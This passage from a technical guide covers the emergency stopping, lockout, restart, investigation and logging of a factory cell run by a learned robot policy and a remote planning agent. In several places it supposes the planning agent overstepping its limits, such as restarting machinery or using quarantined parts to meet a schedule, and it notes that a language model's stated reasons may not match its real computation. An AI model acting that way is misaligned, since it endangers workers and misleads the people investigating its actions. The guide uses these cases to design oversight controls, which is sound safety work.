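| One cell | A local fault that no neighbour can aggravate, such as a leaking gripper | Other cells, if the fault is in the shared policy | 6 |
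| One line, with its conveyor | A conveyor fault, or a person within reach of several machines | Other lines running the same policy | 24 |
| Every cell with the policy | A suspected fault in the policy or an update | The conveyor and other machines that the policy does not control | 72 |

If somebody is in danger, the machines that can reach that person have to stop first, whatever software they run. Stopping every cell that runs the policy, instead of stopping the line, could shut down a cell 200 m away and leave the conveyor running beside an injured person.

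A wide stop also creates safety risks. Suppose one exit in 1,000 goes wrong, for instance because the arm drops its plate during the set-down. With a hundred stops a year, each affecting one cell, an exit would fail once every ten years on average. If each stop affected all twelve cells, an exit would fail more than once a year on average. Technicians would also have twelve cells to check and restart at once, probably under pressure to hurry.

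Frequent wide stops give people a reason to avoid them. If opening any door shuts down the whole line, a worker may put off clearing a small jam or bypass the door switch. DGUV argues that it is better to design a machine so that nobody has a motive to defeat its safeguards than to make the safeguards harder to defeat. A solid wall between two cells costs more than a software change, but it lets one cell stop without the other, which removes much of the motive.

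For very large systems, DGUV allows emergency stops that cover only a section. Workers must be able to recognise the section from the layout, so a boundary that exists only in a control program would not be enough. Each button also needs a sign, and staff need training in what it stops.

When staff suspect a problem with the shared policy but nobody is in immediate danger, they can withdraw its permission in all twelve cells and let each cell follow its exit plan. This avoids twelve hard stops. If the factory has kept a fixed program for the same task, some cells could then return to work without the policy.

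### Parts made before the stop

A stop can damage the plate in the machine, for example if the clamp slips or the cutter leaves a deep mark. That plate is easy to find. Finished parts that the cell produced while something was already wrong are harder to find, because they may be in a crate, in the next machine or on a lorry.

The quarantine should cover every part made since the last point at which the factory has good evidence that the parts were sound. Suppose staff installed an update at 06:00 on Monday and the cell stopped at 14:00 on Wednesday. At twelve plates an hour, the cell has made 672 plates with the new version. If all twelve cells received the update, they have made 8,064.

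Regular measurements can reduce the number of suspect plates, but only for some faults. If an inspector measures one plate in every 24 and the fault would affect every plate, a good result clears all the plates before it, so at most 24 from each cell remain suspect. If the policy only occasionally seats a plate crookedly, one good plate is little evidence that the 23 before it are good. The factory then has to inspect all 672 or show that the fault could not have affected the part's strength or dimensions.

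The inspection also needs to be independent of the policy. A camera system that uses the policy's vision model may miss the same crooked plate the policy missed, whereas a mechanical gauge would not share that error.

Suspect parts belong in a locked, labeled rack, and their serial numbers should be blocked in the factory's stock system. The planning agent should be able to see that block but not remove it. Otherwise, it could find 672 finished parts in stock and use them to fill a late order.

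## Making the cell safe to enter and fit to restart

Suppose a plate has jammed halfway into the fixture of the example cell. The arm has followed the exit plan by stopping and holding the plate in place. A technician must go in to free the plate, and nothing in the cell may move while she is there. Afterwards, someone must decide whether the machinery is fit to run again and whether the AI should control it.

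### Three tasks in recovery

Gao and colleagues divide recovery into three outcomes. Safe-state recovery removes the immediate hazard, task recovery restores the conditions in which the job can succeed, and task resumption continues the job. Achieving one does not guarantee the next. If the technician pulls the jammed plate out and lays it on the floor, the hazard is gone, but the arm cannot pick it up from there and the jam may have bent a locating pin in the fixture. Somebody has to return the plate to the conveyor and check the pin before the arm restarts.

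This middle task is easy to skip because restarting the software looks like a recovery. The screens come back and the fault light goes out, but the plate is still where it was. If the cell controller saved "fixture empty" just before the jam, it will also call for another plate. A sensor error of that kind appears to have brought in the robot that killed Wanda Holbrook.

Gao and colleagues accept that saved models and task estimates help with a restart, but they require fresh observations of the robot and its surroundings before the robot reuses an old plan. The stop can invalidate the plan by leaving the arm where no step normally begins. The technician also changes the scene by moving plates and sometimes knocking a camera.

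### Getting into the cell

The order of entry matters, because each step protects the person doing the next one.

1. Stop the machinery and block the AI's commands at the command gate. If the gripper still holds a plate, support the plate, because the next step also cuts power to the vacuum pump.
2. Isolate every energy source. In the example cell, this means opening the disconnect switches for the arm, the machining centre and the nearby section of conveyor, and closing the valve on the air line.
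3. Lock each switch and valve in the off position with a personal padlock, and keep the key.
4. Release or restrain the stored energy in the clamp, the motor drives and the raised spindle head.
5. Verify the result by measuring the voltage, reading the clamp's own pressure gauge and trying to start each machine from its panel. Return the start controls to off afterwards.
6. Enter.

The technician may have to support the plate from outside the arm's reach, for example by sliding a stand under it on rails. If she can't, she would be working beside a live arm, so a supervisor needs a separate written procedure for that step.

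The US lockout rule, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, requires each lock to identify the employee who applied it. ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine, advises employers to let only that employee remove it, except where the rule allows otherwise. If two technicians go in, each fits a lock, and the power stays off until both have come out.

OSHA also requires a written procedure for most machines. It exempts some simple ones, but the example cell would not qualify because it has several energy sources and can hold stored energy. An authorised employee who does not use the procedure must inspect it at least once a year.

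Some repairs need power, because a technician may have to move the arm a few centimetres to free the plate, or watch a sensor while the arm passes it. For such work inside the fence, OSHA advises putting the robot in manual mode and warns that some safeguards for automatic operation may then be inactive. The technician therefore relies on the low speed limit and the hand-held enabling switch. After the powered work, she should isolate and lock the machinery again before reaching into it.

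### Why an emergency stop does not count as lockout

Under the US rule, a lock must secure an *energy isolating device*, which physically prevents the transmission or release of energy. Disconnect switches, line valves and solid blocks qualify, but push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices do not. J. J. Keller's *Power buttons not energy isolating devices* explains that an emergency stop typically interrupts a control circuit, so pressing it does not normally meet this requirement.

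The difference is practical as well as legal. After an emergency stop in the example cell, the drives are still connected to the mains, the clamp still has compressed air, and anyone passing can release the stop button.

A lockable emergency stop would solve only the last of these problems. An engineer at a building-products company proposed one to OSHA in 2002. His circuit had two monitored channels and duplicate contactors, and he intended it to stop the machine and prevent a restart even after any single failure. OSHA (2003) replied that the lockable switch was still a control-circuit device and could not serve as lockout, however reliable the rest of the circuit. OSHA has since archived the letter and warns that it may no longer represent policy, but the letter uses the same definition as the rule.

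It also describes an exception in which a sufficiently reliable stop circuit can protect people during minor servicing that is routine, repetitive and integral to production. In the example cell, wiping a camera lens several times a shift might qualify if the gate switch and the safety controller gave effective protection. Freeing a jammed plate probably would not, because the rule lists unjamming as servicing and a jam that happens once a month is unlikely to count as routine.

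An integrator cannot exempt the example cell from OSHA's isolation requirement by choosing a better safety controller. A manufacturer could reasonably object that modern safety circuits are very reliable and that full isolation takes time. In a request for information, *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2019), OSHA asked about control-circuit devices and robots as two areas where it might modernise the rule, but the request did not itself change the rule. Companies can also apply for a formal exemption, and OSHA's *Gestamp West Virginia LLC* (2021) confirms that one company has a permanent variance from the isolation requirement.

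### A death in a system that was still live

In January 1979, Robert Williams, a Ford employee in Michigan, went into an automated storage system to investigate a malfunction. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), he had entered the third level when a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, says instead that the inventory system had a fault and Williams went to fetch parts by hand. She adds that half an hour passed before anyone found his body. In both accounts, a fault led him to go in while the vehicles could still move.

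A jury awarded $10 million against Litton, the company that had designed and built the system. Litton then settled for less without admitting negligence. It tried to recover the money from Ford, alleging that Ford had promised to train its employees and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout system was on. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989) because the family had sued Litton for its own fault and Ford had never expressly agreed to cover Litton's losses. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the allegation was true.

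If it was true, the storage system had a lockout that nobody had used. Protection is weak when the person going inside relies on somebody else remembering to switch it on, so the padlock and its key should belong to the person going inside. The US lockout rule, OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), appeared more than ten years later, on 1 September.

Williams's errand was typical of the situations in which robots injure people. OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan indicating that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, during programming, testing, set-up, repair and adjustment. The agency's summary gives no counts, so readers cannot use it to work out how much more dangerous an hour of maintenance is than an hour of production. The pattern is plausible, though, because maintenance brings people within the robot's reach.

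In one of OSHA's examples, a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand. OSHA lists missing or faulty lockout as a possible cause and also notes that restoring power should not have made the robot move.

### Resetting without restarting

Similarly, under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, releasing the stop button may permit a restart but must not cause one. The person releasing it may be unable to see behind the machining centre, or may not know why somebody else pressed it.

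A sensor can cause the same problem. In another of OSHA's examples, a service contractor cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled the robot to resume its programmed path, and the robot struck the contractor.

Restarting the example cell takes four separate actions. Somebody releases the button and, after checking that the cell is empty, resets the safety controller at a panel outside the fence. A start command then allows the machinery to move under its stored routines. An authorised person can return command authority to the AI only after these three steps. The planning agent should have no access to the reset or the start command, because an agent trying to meet a delivery schedule might otherwise start the machinery as soon as the safety controller allowed it.

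Gao and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people, permits automatic resumption under defined conditions after a monitored stop. But automatic resumption would be dangerous in the example cell, because the scanner detects legs 200 mm above the floor and could miss a technician kneeling on the bed of the machining centre.

### From standstill to full speed

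PackML gives machines from different manufacturers the same names for their states, which helps staff see how far a restart has got. After an emergency stop, the machine is Aborted. A Clear command takes it through Clearing to Stopped, a Reset command takes it through Resetting to Idle, and a Start command takes it through Starting to Execute, its working state. The table shows one way to map the example cell's restart to these states.

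| Step | What the technician has to establish | PackML state |
|---|---|---|
| Find the plate | Every plate is where the job record places it | Aborted, then Clearing |
| Re-home the arm | The arm is at its known starting position | Resetting |
| Clear old commands | No movement or job from before the stop can run | Resetting |
| Check the sensors | The scanner detects a test piece and the cameras have not moved | Resetting |
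| Confirm the model version | The loaded policy is the approved one | Resetting, then Idle |
| Run slowly | The first plates load correctly | Execute, in a reduced-speed mode |
| Return to full speed | The results justify normal production | Execute, in production mode |

A person should look for the plate as well as check the controller's record. If the record lists three plates and the technician can find only two, the third may be inside the machine.

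Re-homing moves the arm to a known position, and the automatic route can be hazardous if the arm starts from an unusual position. The technician should choose the path and drive the arm at low speed while the command gate continues to reject every command from the AI.

The shutdown has flushed the action chunk, but other commands may remain. The cell controller might still hold an instruction to close the clamp, which would take effect when the air supply is restored. Whoever reapproves the twelve queued jobs should also check that none refers to a plate that is now damaged or in quarantine.

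The camera check deserves more time than it usually gets. Gao and colleagues report a benchmark test in which changing the camera's position cut one policy's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%. That policy used a single external view, so a cell with several cameras may be less affected. A technician freeing a plate can easily knock a camera bracket out of position, and the cell's computers would still show the camera as working.

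The technician can confirm the model version by comparing checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file's contents change. OSHA recommends comparing checksums to find out whether anyone has altered a robot's safety settings since the last inspection, and the method works equally well for a policy. The check has to cover the version in the computer's memory, which can differ from the approved version because, as Gao and colleagues point out, releasing a version does not activate it on a robot.

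At 250 mm/s, the example arm would travel about 34 mm after a stop signal, compared with 250 mm at 1 m/s, assuming the same reaction time and deceleration. This makes a collision much less dangerous, but a plate dropped from 1.5 m hits the floor just as hard, so people should stay outside the fence during the slow run. Faults that depend on timing, such as a late action chunk, may not appear at this speed, so the cell should spend some time at half speed before returning to 1 m/s.

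A stored routine can load the first plate while the policy receives the camera images and proposes movements that the command gate blocks. If the proposals differ widely from what the routine does, the policy is not ready to take over. ThriftyDAgger, a method that Gao and colleagues review, uses a similar test. It returns control to the robot when the robot's proposed action agrees with the human supervisor's and the estimated risk has fallen below a set threshold. In a study with ten participants supervising simulated robots, the method improved performance and reduced the burden of intervening. However, it estimates only the risk that the task will fail, and a movement can complete the task and still endanger somebody.

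PackML states do not indicate who commands the machine, so the display should show the AI's authority separately from the word "Execute". Nor is "Stopped" or "Aborted" on a screen evidence that anyone has isolated the power.

PackML uses the Held state for a pause caused by the machine's own condition. This state needs particular care because an Unhold command returns the machine to work without a full reset. In the example cell, the robot must not resume the old action chunk after Unhold, so the policy has to compute new movements from current images before the robot moves again.

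### When the cause is in the model

If the arm dropped a plate because a suction cup was worn, the technician can replace the cup and start again. But if the policy chose a bad grip, restarting the same version leaves the fault in place, and the policy will probably make the same mistake on a similar plate.

A clean restart is weak evidence that the fault has been fixed. If the policy grips one plate in 200 badly, a slow run of twelve plates has a 94% chance of passing without a drop. At twelve plates an hour, the next failure would come after about 17 hours on average, probably on a different shift.

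Staff first have to establish whether the model caused the failure. Gao and colleagues list several possible explanations for a missed grasp, including a wrong position estimate, a calibration error and a delayed command. Each needs a different remedy; new training data would not fix a slow network, for example. If nobody can identify the cause before production is due to resume, it is safer to assume that the model contributed. The factory can then load plates with a fixed program, if it has kept one, while the investigation continues.

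If the model was at fault, the factory has three ways to bring the AI back. The signatures in the table are a proposal for the example cell, based on who has the knowledge to judge each option.

| Option | When it fits | Main weakness | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to the previous version | The fault began with an update | The old version may not suit the cell as it is now | Model engineer and maintenance lead |
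| Keep the version but restrict its work | The fault occurs only in conditions that staff can identify and exclude | The restriction may miss the real cause | Safety engineer, on the model engineer's written account of the fault |
| Restart with a corrected version after retesting | Neither of the other options removes the fault | It is slow, and the correction may add a new fault | Model engineer for the correction, safety engineer for its use in the cell |

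Rollback is usually the fastest option and the right first choice when a fault appears soon after an update. But Gao and colleagues warn that it may not restore the earlier behaviour if something physical has changed. If staff moved a camera by 5 cm to suit the new version, the old version will receive images from a position it has never used. Staff must therefore roll back the whole configuration, including the calibration and the settings of any monitor adjusted for the new version. The maintenance lead signs for the rollback because the model engineer may not know what has changed on the floor.

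A restriction has to match the fault. Halving the arm's speed would help if the policy sometimes moved too close to the machine door, but it would do little to fix a poor grip. If the grip were the problem, the cell might accept only clean, flat plates of one thickness until the model engineer had a correction. The command gate or the safety controller must enforce the restriction, because a written instruction telling the planning agent to avoid oily plates relies on the AI to restrict itself. The restriction also needs an expiry date, or it may become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

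A corrected version of the policy needs the most evidence before restart. Gao and colleagues argue that release tests should exercise an updated policy together with its monitor, filter and fallback, because an update can invalidate any of them. In the example cell, a policy that grips plates nearer the centre might approach the fixture from a new angle. The set-down routine might then have no clear path to the stand, and this problem would not be visible in the loading results, even if they improved.

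For all three options, the production manager should not be the only person to sign, because a manager who has to meet the day's output target has a reason to accept weak evidence. The planning agent should not sign at all, even if it prepares the paperwork.

### What false stops cost

If a full recovery takes 12 minutes and the cell needs two in a 480-minute shift, it loses 24 minutes, or 5% of the shift, which is about five plates. With twelve such cells, the factory would lose about 58 plates a shift.

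An AI monitor could make this much worse. The monitor considered earlier raises a false alarm about once every 67 minutes of running. If each false alarm led to a 12-minute recovery, the cell would spend 15% of its time on these recoveries.

As with wide stops, the lost time gives people a motive to bypass safeguards. A technician who tapes down the gate switch might free a jam in two minutes instead of twelve. Doing this twice a shift visibly saves 20 minutes, while the accident it makes possible may not happen for years. OSHA warns that pressure to resume work, whether from employers or workers themselves, can lead people to miss shutdown steps or overlook where a colleague is standing.

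Accident reports confirm that people get round safeguards. Posch describes the death in 1981 of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan. Opening the safety fence would have cut the robot's power, but he climbed over it. He accidentally activated the robot, which crushed him, and his colleagues did not know how to turn it off. In 1984, a 34-year-old American die-casting operator bypassed the interlocked entrance by crossing a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the back end of the robot crushed him. He had completed a week of robotics training three weeks earlier.

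Posch attributes this kind of behaviour to human nature. OSHA describes an accident that closely resembles the 1984 death and lists other possible causes, including a perimeter that let a worker in without triggering a stop and a badly placed post against which the robot pinned the victim. OSHA's explanation is more useful to a designer, who can raise a fence or move a post.

Neither death followed a series of false stops, and two cases are too few to estimate how often people bypass safeguards. The link between false stops and bypassing is an inference from the motive, but it is a strong enough reason to make legitimate recovery quick.

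Much of the 12 minutes is unnecessary when nobody has entered and nothing has fallen. For example, if the scanner stopped the arm because sunlight reached its lens, a technician can confirm the cause from outside, check that the whole cell is empty, reset the safety controller and let the arm continue from Held with newly computed movements. If this takes two minutes, two such stops take up less than 1% of the shift. Anyone who needs to reach into the machinery still has to lock it out.

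A blind on the window would prevent the next false stop altogether.

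## Recording what happened

A technician can explain some stops without records, for example by finding sunlight on the scanner's lens, but a dropped plate is harder to explain. The policy may have directed the gripper too near the plate's edge, a suction cup may have leaked, or the robot controller may have released the plate by mistake. By the time anyone investigates, the arm has moved, and a restart may have cleared the controllers' memory.

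### What an investigator needs to know

| Question | Records that answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the AI perceive? | The images and joint readings the policy used, and the status messages the planning agent received |
| What did it propose? | Every action chunk, job entry and conveyor command, saved before any check |
| What did the cell allow? | The command gate's decisions and reasons, and the authority and limits in force |
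| What did the machinery do? | Measured joint positions, motor currents, gripper vacuum and clamp pressure |
| Who or what triggered the stop? | The first safety input to change, or the person or account that withdrew permission |
| How long did each step take? | The times of detection, stop signal, standstill and completed exit |
| Who restarted the cell? | The reset, the start command and the return of authority to the AI, each with a name |

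Or's review proposes a minimal record for each decision at a command gate, consisting of the observations, the proposed action, the limits in force, the decision, the timing and the software versions. This record covers the first three questions well, but it has no field for what the machine did next or who restarted it. In the example cell, the robot controller, the safety controller and the reset panel have to supply that information.

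Comparing the records narrows down where the fault occurred. If the policy proposed gripping the plate at its centre and the arm gripped it 40 mm away, the investigator should start with the calibration and the robot controller. If the proposed grip was itself 40 mm off, the investigator should start with the images and the model.

The investigator also needs the checksum of the policy in memory, the camera calibration, the gate's rules and the speed limits. This configuration rarely changes, so the recorder can save it at start-up and after every change. The recorder can also log each grant, restriction and withdrawal of authority when it occurs. A permission may expire without producing a message, so the entry for each grant has to include its expiry time.

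### Black boxes for robots

Large aircraft began carrying flight data recorders in 1958. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, called an "ethical black box". *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. The recorder stores sensor readings, motor commands, actual positions and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's operation.

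The team suggests that a robot could use these records to answer "Why did you just do that?", but concedes that this would break the one-way rule because the robot would have to read its own recorder. A separate copy of the data would avoid the problem.

The draft leaves too much open for the example cell. It requires records of the robot's operation to include the robot's clock time and a checksum, but motor positions, images and decisions are optional, so a recorder could comply without saving any of those three.

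*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a small trial in February 2024 that tested how useful such a recorder is to investigators. Volunteers acted out two accidents involving a warehouse worker in a powered exoskeleton. In the first, a colleague fell during a scuffle and accused the worker of pushing him. In the second, a box fell on the worker, who blamed the exoskeleton, while a manager blamed the worker's emotional state. Two volunteer investigators, who had not seen either accident, then interviewed everyone and examined the log.

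The log was conclusive in the second case. All its values dropped to zero at the time of the fall, which revealed the power loss that the organisers had planned. In the first case, the log showed no arm movement at the time of the scuffle, so the worker might not have pushed his colleague. But the investigators had little confidence in that conclusion because a fault had prevented the recorder from capturing the muscle-sensor data.

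The trial had no comparison group working without the log, and a total power loss is an easy fault to recognise. The recorder was also slow, storing twelve values once a second. Between readings, the example arm can travel a metre or a dropped plate can reach the floor. A recorder for the cell has to be much faster, and it should raise an alarm when a sensor stops supplying data, so that nobody discovers the gap only after an accident.

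### How much to record

The table assumes that the recorder saves five signals for each of the arm's six axes: target position, measured position, speed, motor current and temperature. It also saves video from four cameras and the smaller images that the policy receives each time it plans, which is twice a second in this example.

| Data | Calculation | Rate | Two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm signals | 6 axes × 5 signals × 4 bytes × 1,000 per second | 120 kB/s | 14 MB |
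| Compressed video | 4 cameras × 8 Mbit/s | 4 MB/s | 480 MB |
| Policy's images | 4 images × 224 × 224 pixels × 3 bytes × 2 per second | 1.2 MB/s | 144 MB |

The images the policy received need their own entry in the log because video compression discards detail that the policy may have reacted to. Logging the action chunks adds only a few kilobytes a second.

Together, these data come to about 5.3 MB/s, or 460 GB a day. A *rolling buffer* avoids keeping it all by holding a fixed length of recording and continually overwriting the oldest part. When the cell stops, the recorder copies the buffer to permanent storage, preserving the data from before the trigger.

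*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that a flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. In the example cell, a six-minute buffer would take 1.9 GB and cover the full five-minute cycle for each plate. A two-minute buffer would cover most collisions, but if a plate slipped during machining because the arm had seated it crookedly three minutes earlier, the recording would not show the arm placing it. The recorder should also continue for at least a minute after the trigger, since the exit plan allows up to 60 s to finish a cut.

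Some causes occur long before the stop, such as a software update two days earlier. A separate log of versions, permissions, faults and resets is small enough to run continuously. Eide and Holt calculate that one reading a second produces about 150 million entries in five years and warn that the storage is not trivial, but at 200 bytes an entry this is only 30 GB, about as much as the example cell's sensors and cameras produce in an hour and a half.

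Other failures never trigger a stop. If the policy grips a plate badly but the plate still reaches the fixture, the buffer overwrites the evidence. Saving one set of the policy's images for every plate would take about 170 MB a day and help staff trace faults found later in finished parts. A "save" button outside the fence would also let a worker keep the recording of a near miss.

### Putting events in order

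The records come from several computers, each with its own clock. If the clock on the policy's computer is 100 milliseconds ahead of the safety controller's, a movement command issued just before a stop can appear to come after it. An investigator might then wrongly conclude that the command gate had failed. Setting the clocks once at installation is not enough, because a clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day.

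The computers in the cell should synchronise their clocks over the local network to within a millisecond, during which the arm moves at most 1 mm. The remote server's clock will be less accurate, so the proxy should record when each request from the planning agent arrives. Winfield and colleagues' draft standard includes both the robot's time and the recorder's time in every record, so that an investigator can measure the difference between the clocks and correct for it.

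### Protecting the record

A recording is weak evidence if the AI or anyone responsible for the accident could have changed it. *Append-only* storage accepts new records but does not let its users alter or delete old ones. An administrator with disk access may still be able to bypass this restriction, so the record also needs a way to detect changes, known as tamper evidence.

Eide and Holt recommend a *hash chain*, in which each record includes a cryptographic hash of the one before it, or a similar signed structure. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from data, and it is practically impossible to find different data that give the same code. If somebody alters record 500, its hash no longer matches the value in record 501.

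Someone who alters the recording could recalculate every later hash to hide the change. To expose this, the recorder can send its latest hash to an outside organisation every minute. A rewritten chain would then not match the outside copy, except possibly when only entries from the last minute were changed. The hash is about 32 bytes long and does not reveal the contents of the recording.

The black-box draft does not provide this protection. It specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which can detect accidental damage but not a deliberate change by someone who also replaces the checksum.

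A hash chain also cannot establish that the original data were true. If the policy's computer supplies the only copy of the camera images, faulty or compromised software could send the recorder an old image, and the chain would preserve it intact. The recorder should therefore save both video taken directly from the cameras and the images that the policy reports using. A mismatch between the two would be useful evidence.

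In the example cell, the recorder should have its own administrator account and receive data through one-way links, so neither the policy nor the planning agent can reach its storage. A recorder failure puts nobody in immediate danger, so the cell can finish the current plate and wait for a repair before starting another.

### Power for the recorder

A power failure may be the event that needs explaining, so the recorder cannot depend on the cell's power supply. A recorder that draws 15 W and takes ten seconds to finish writing needs 15 W × 10 s = 150 joules. A one-farad capacitor discharging from 24 to 12 volts supplies 216 joules, which leaves some margin.

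If the six-minute buffer is in ordinary memory, which loses its contents without power, the recorder has to write 1.9 GB in those ten seconds, or 190 MB/s. A good solid-state drive can do this, but a cheap memory card may not be able to. The recorder could instead write everything to the drive as it arrives, leaving only the last moments to save. At 460 GB a day, this would use up a drive rated for 600 TB of writing in about three and a half years.

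Ten seconds of backup power is enough for the recorder to save the data it has already captured, but may be too short to record the accident. With its reservoir, the gripper could hold the plate for about 80 seconds after a power cut, so the recorder would have shut down more than a minute before the plate fell. Running the recorder and four 5 W cameras for two minutes takes 4,200 joules, or about 1.2 watt-hours, which a small battery can supply.

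The recorder's battery should be in a cabinet outside the fence. The EU Machinery Regulation allows some circuits to stay connected after isolation "to protect information", provided that special steps keep the operator safe. With the battery outside the fence, the technician can lock out the machinery without leaving a mains circuit live inside the cell to power the recorder.

### What a log can show about why a model acted

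*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that recording the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". This is plausible when a separate module evaluates the robot's options in explicit steps. The policy in the example cell instead turns images into movements through a very large number of calculations, most of which have no obvious meaning on their own.

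Engineers can still use a log of the policy's inputs and outputs to run experiments. They can load the same model version, give it the saved images and check whether it proposes the same bad grip. If it does, they can change one feature of the images at a time. For example, they might find that the policy chooses the bad grip in 97 of 100 replays with a reflection on the plate, but in only three after they edit the reflection out. That would be strong evidence that the reflection affected the choice, though it would not explain how training produced this weakness.

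Replay only works if the factory has kept the exact model. A policy with three billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes 6 GB, so there is little reason to delete old versions. Some policies use random numbers to generate movements. The recorder has to save the seed, the starting value for these numbers, or a replay may produce a different movement from the same images.

The planning agent can write a reason for each decision, and the black-box draft has a field for it. The reason is worth saving, but an investigator should treat it as unverified, because a language model can produce a convincing explanation that does not match the calculations behind its decision. If the agent writes that it rerouted a plate because the conveyor was blocked, the investigator can at least check whether the conveyor had reported a blockage.

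### What EU law requires

The Machinery Regulation requires machinery to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to keep this information easily accessible at all times. Machinery must also collect evidence of interventions in its software and changes to its configuration, whether legitimate or not. The regulation sets retention periods for two kinds of record. The AI Act's logging rules do not currently apply directly to machinery.

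| Rule | What it covers | Period | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, software log | Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after the machine is on the market or in service | Five years after the upload | Solely to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request |
| Machinery Regulation, decision data | Safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems | One year after collection | As above, and only for machinery with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and varying levels of autonomy |
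| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic recording of events in high-risk AI systems | The system's lifetime, as a required capability | No direct application to machinery |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Logs under the control of the AI system's provider | Appropriate to the system's purpose, and normally at least six months | No direct application to machinery |

The one-year rule may miss the records that someone investigating the example cell would most want. It covers decisions by software that performs a safety function, which could include an AI monitor that requests stops. The learned policy chooses grips and paths but is not the cell's safety system, so on a plain reading the rule does not require anyone to keep the policy's images or action chunks. It is also debatable whether a policy that stays fixed after training counts as "self-evolving".

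Article 12 would not fill this gap by itself. According to Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring of the system in use. *Article 12, EU AI Act* specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which are listed in a different annex. Article 12 does not say that logs must be append-only or tamper-evident, although Eide and Holt write that the AI Act requires both. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the six-month minimum but allows other laws, particularly on data protection, to set a different period.

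An amending regulation of July 2026, also on EUR-Lex, removed machinery from the AI Act's direct logging rules. It requires the European Commission to add corresponding rules to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, for high-risk AI systems that are machinery or safety components of machinery. These rules must reflect the AI Act's Article 19 and the section containing Article 12, but the amending regulation does not list Article 26, which sets duties for companies that use AI systems. The factory running the example cell may therefore never have a matching duty to keep logs.

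A factory that wants to investigate its own accidents should decide what to record based on the questions an investigator would ask, rather than on these legal minimums. It should then check that the records also satisfy the law.

### Workers' privacy

Cameras that record a falling plate can also record how often a technician takes a break. Workers may reasonably fear that their employer will use the recordings to discipline them or measure their pace. The amending regulation leaves the EU's data-protection law in force, so an employer required to keep logs must still follow that law when using the footage.

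The rolling buffer overwrites recordings of ordinary work within minutes, which removes most of the privacy problem. The factory can also point the cameras at the machinery and leave out microphones, which the black-box draft lists as optional. It can forbid using recordings for discipline or performance reviews and require a workers' representative to approve access. Blurring faces in the saved copy would protect privacy but might hide whether somebody was looking at the arm, so it is better to blur the working copy and keep the original encrypted.

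The recorder can encrypt each recording with a separate key and destroy that key when the retention period ends. This makes the video, and any personal data in it, unreadable without altering the append-only storage or breaking the hash chain. The same method suits recordings of false stops, which staff have little reason to keep for more than a few weeks.

Recordings can protect workers too. In the staged scuffle, the only technical evidence about the push favoured the accused man. In the Wanda Holbrook case, a recording might have shown what she did and which sensor failed.

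### Trade secrets

The supplier of the policy may object to opening the records because the policy's inputs and outputs would help a competitor copy the model. The factory may have similar worries about images of a customer's unreleased parts. Both concerns are legitimate, but keeping the records closed could let the company with the most to lose from an investigation control the evidence.

The factory can keep the recordings and the supplier can keep the model. An independent organisation can hold an encrypted copy of the model in case the supplier closes or deletes it. After an accident, an investigator can compare the model's checksum with the one in the log and watch the supplier replay the saved images through the model. This lets the investigator test the model's behaviour without receiving a copy of it.

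The purchase contract should guarantee this access before the cell starts work. It should also cover the planning agent, whose provider may hold the only record of what happened on the remote server. The proxy's log would show which commands the agent sent to the factory, but not what information the agent had when it selected them.

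## Why one mechanism cannot meet all five requirements

In a cell of ordinary complexity, no single device or action can stop the machinery, separate the AI from it, contain the remaining hazards, allow safe recovery and record the event. Such a cell has some equipment that needs power to stay safe, and at least one computer that commands the machinery but runs on a supply the cell's main switch does not control. The example cell has both, because its gripper needs a vacuum pump and its planning agent runs on a remote server.

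A *mechanism* is a device or action together with its direct effect. Opening the main switch is one mechanism, while pressing a button wired to the drives, the command gate and the recorder sets off three.

Better equipment would not remove the difficulty, because some of the requirements conflict.

### Where the requirements conflict

Cutting the power is the surest way to stop the arm, but the gripper needs power to hold the plate and the recorder needs it to save the evidence. Under the EU Machinery Regulation, a machine must normally cut the energy supply to the actuators of hazardous functions once those functions have stopped, but a power interruption must not make a held piece fall. An integrator can satisfy both rules by giving the vacuum pump its own supply or by fitting a mechanical catch, but either one is a second mechanism. ISO 13850 likewise notes that magnetic chucks and braking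 devices may have to keep running during an emergency stop.

Gao and colleagues point out that a robot needs a safe waiting behaviour if human help will take longer than the remaining safety margin. Holding the plate with the pump off does not provide one, because the gripper's reservoir lasts only about 80 s after a power cut and a full recovery takes about 12 minutes.

Even stopping can take two mechanisms, such as the stopping policy and the damping mode on Long and colleagues' humanoid.

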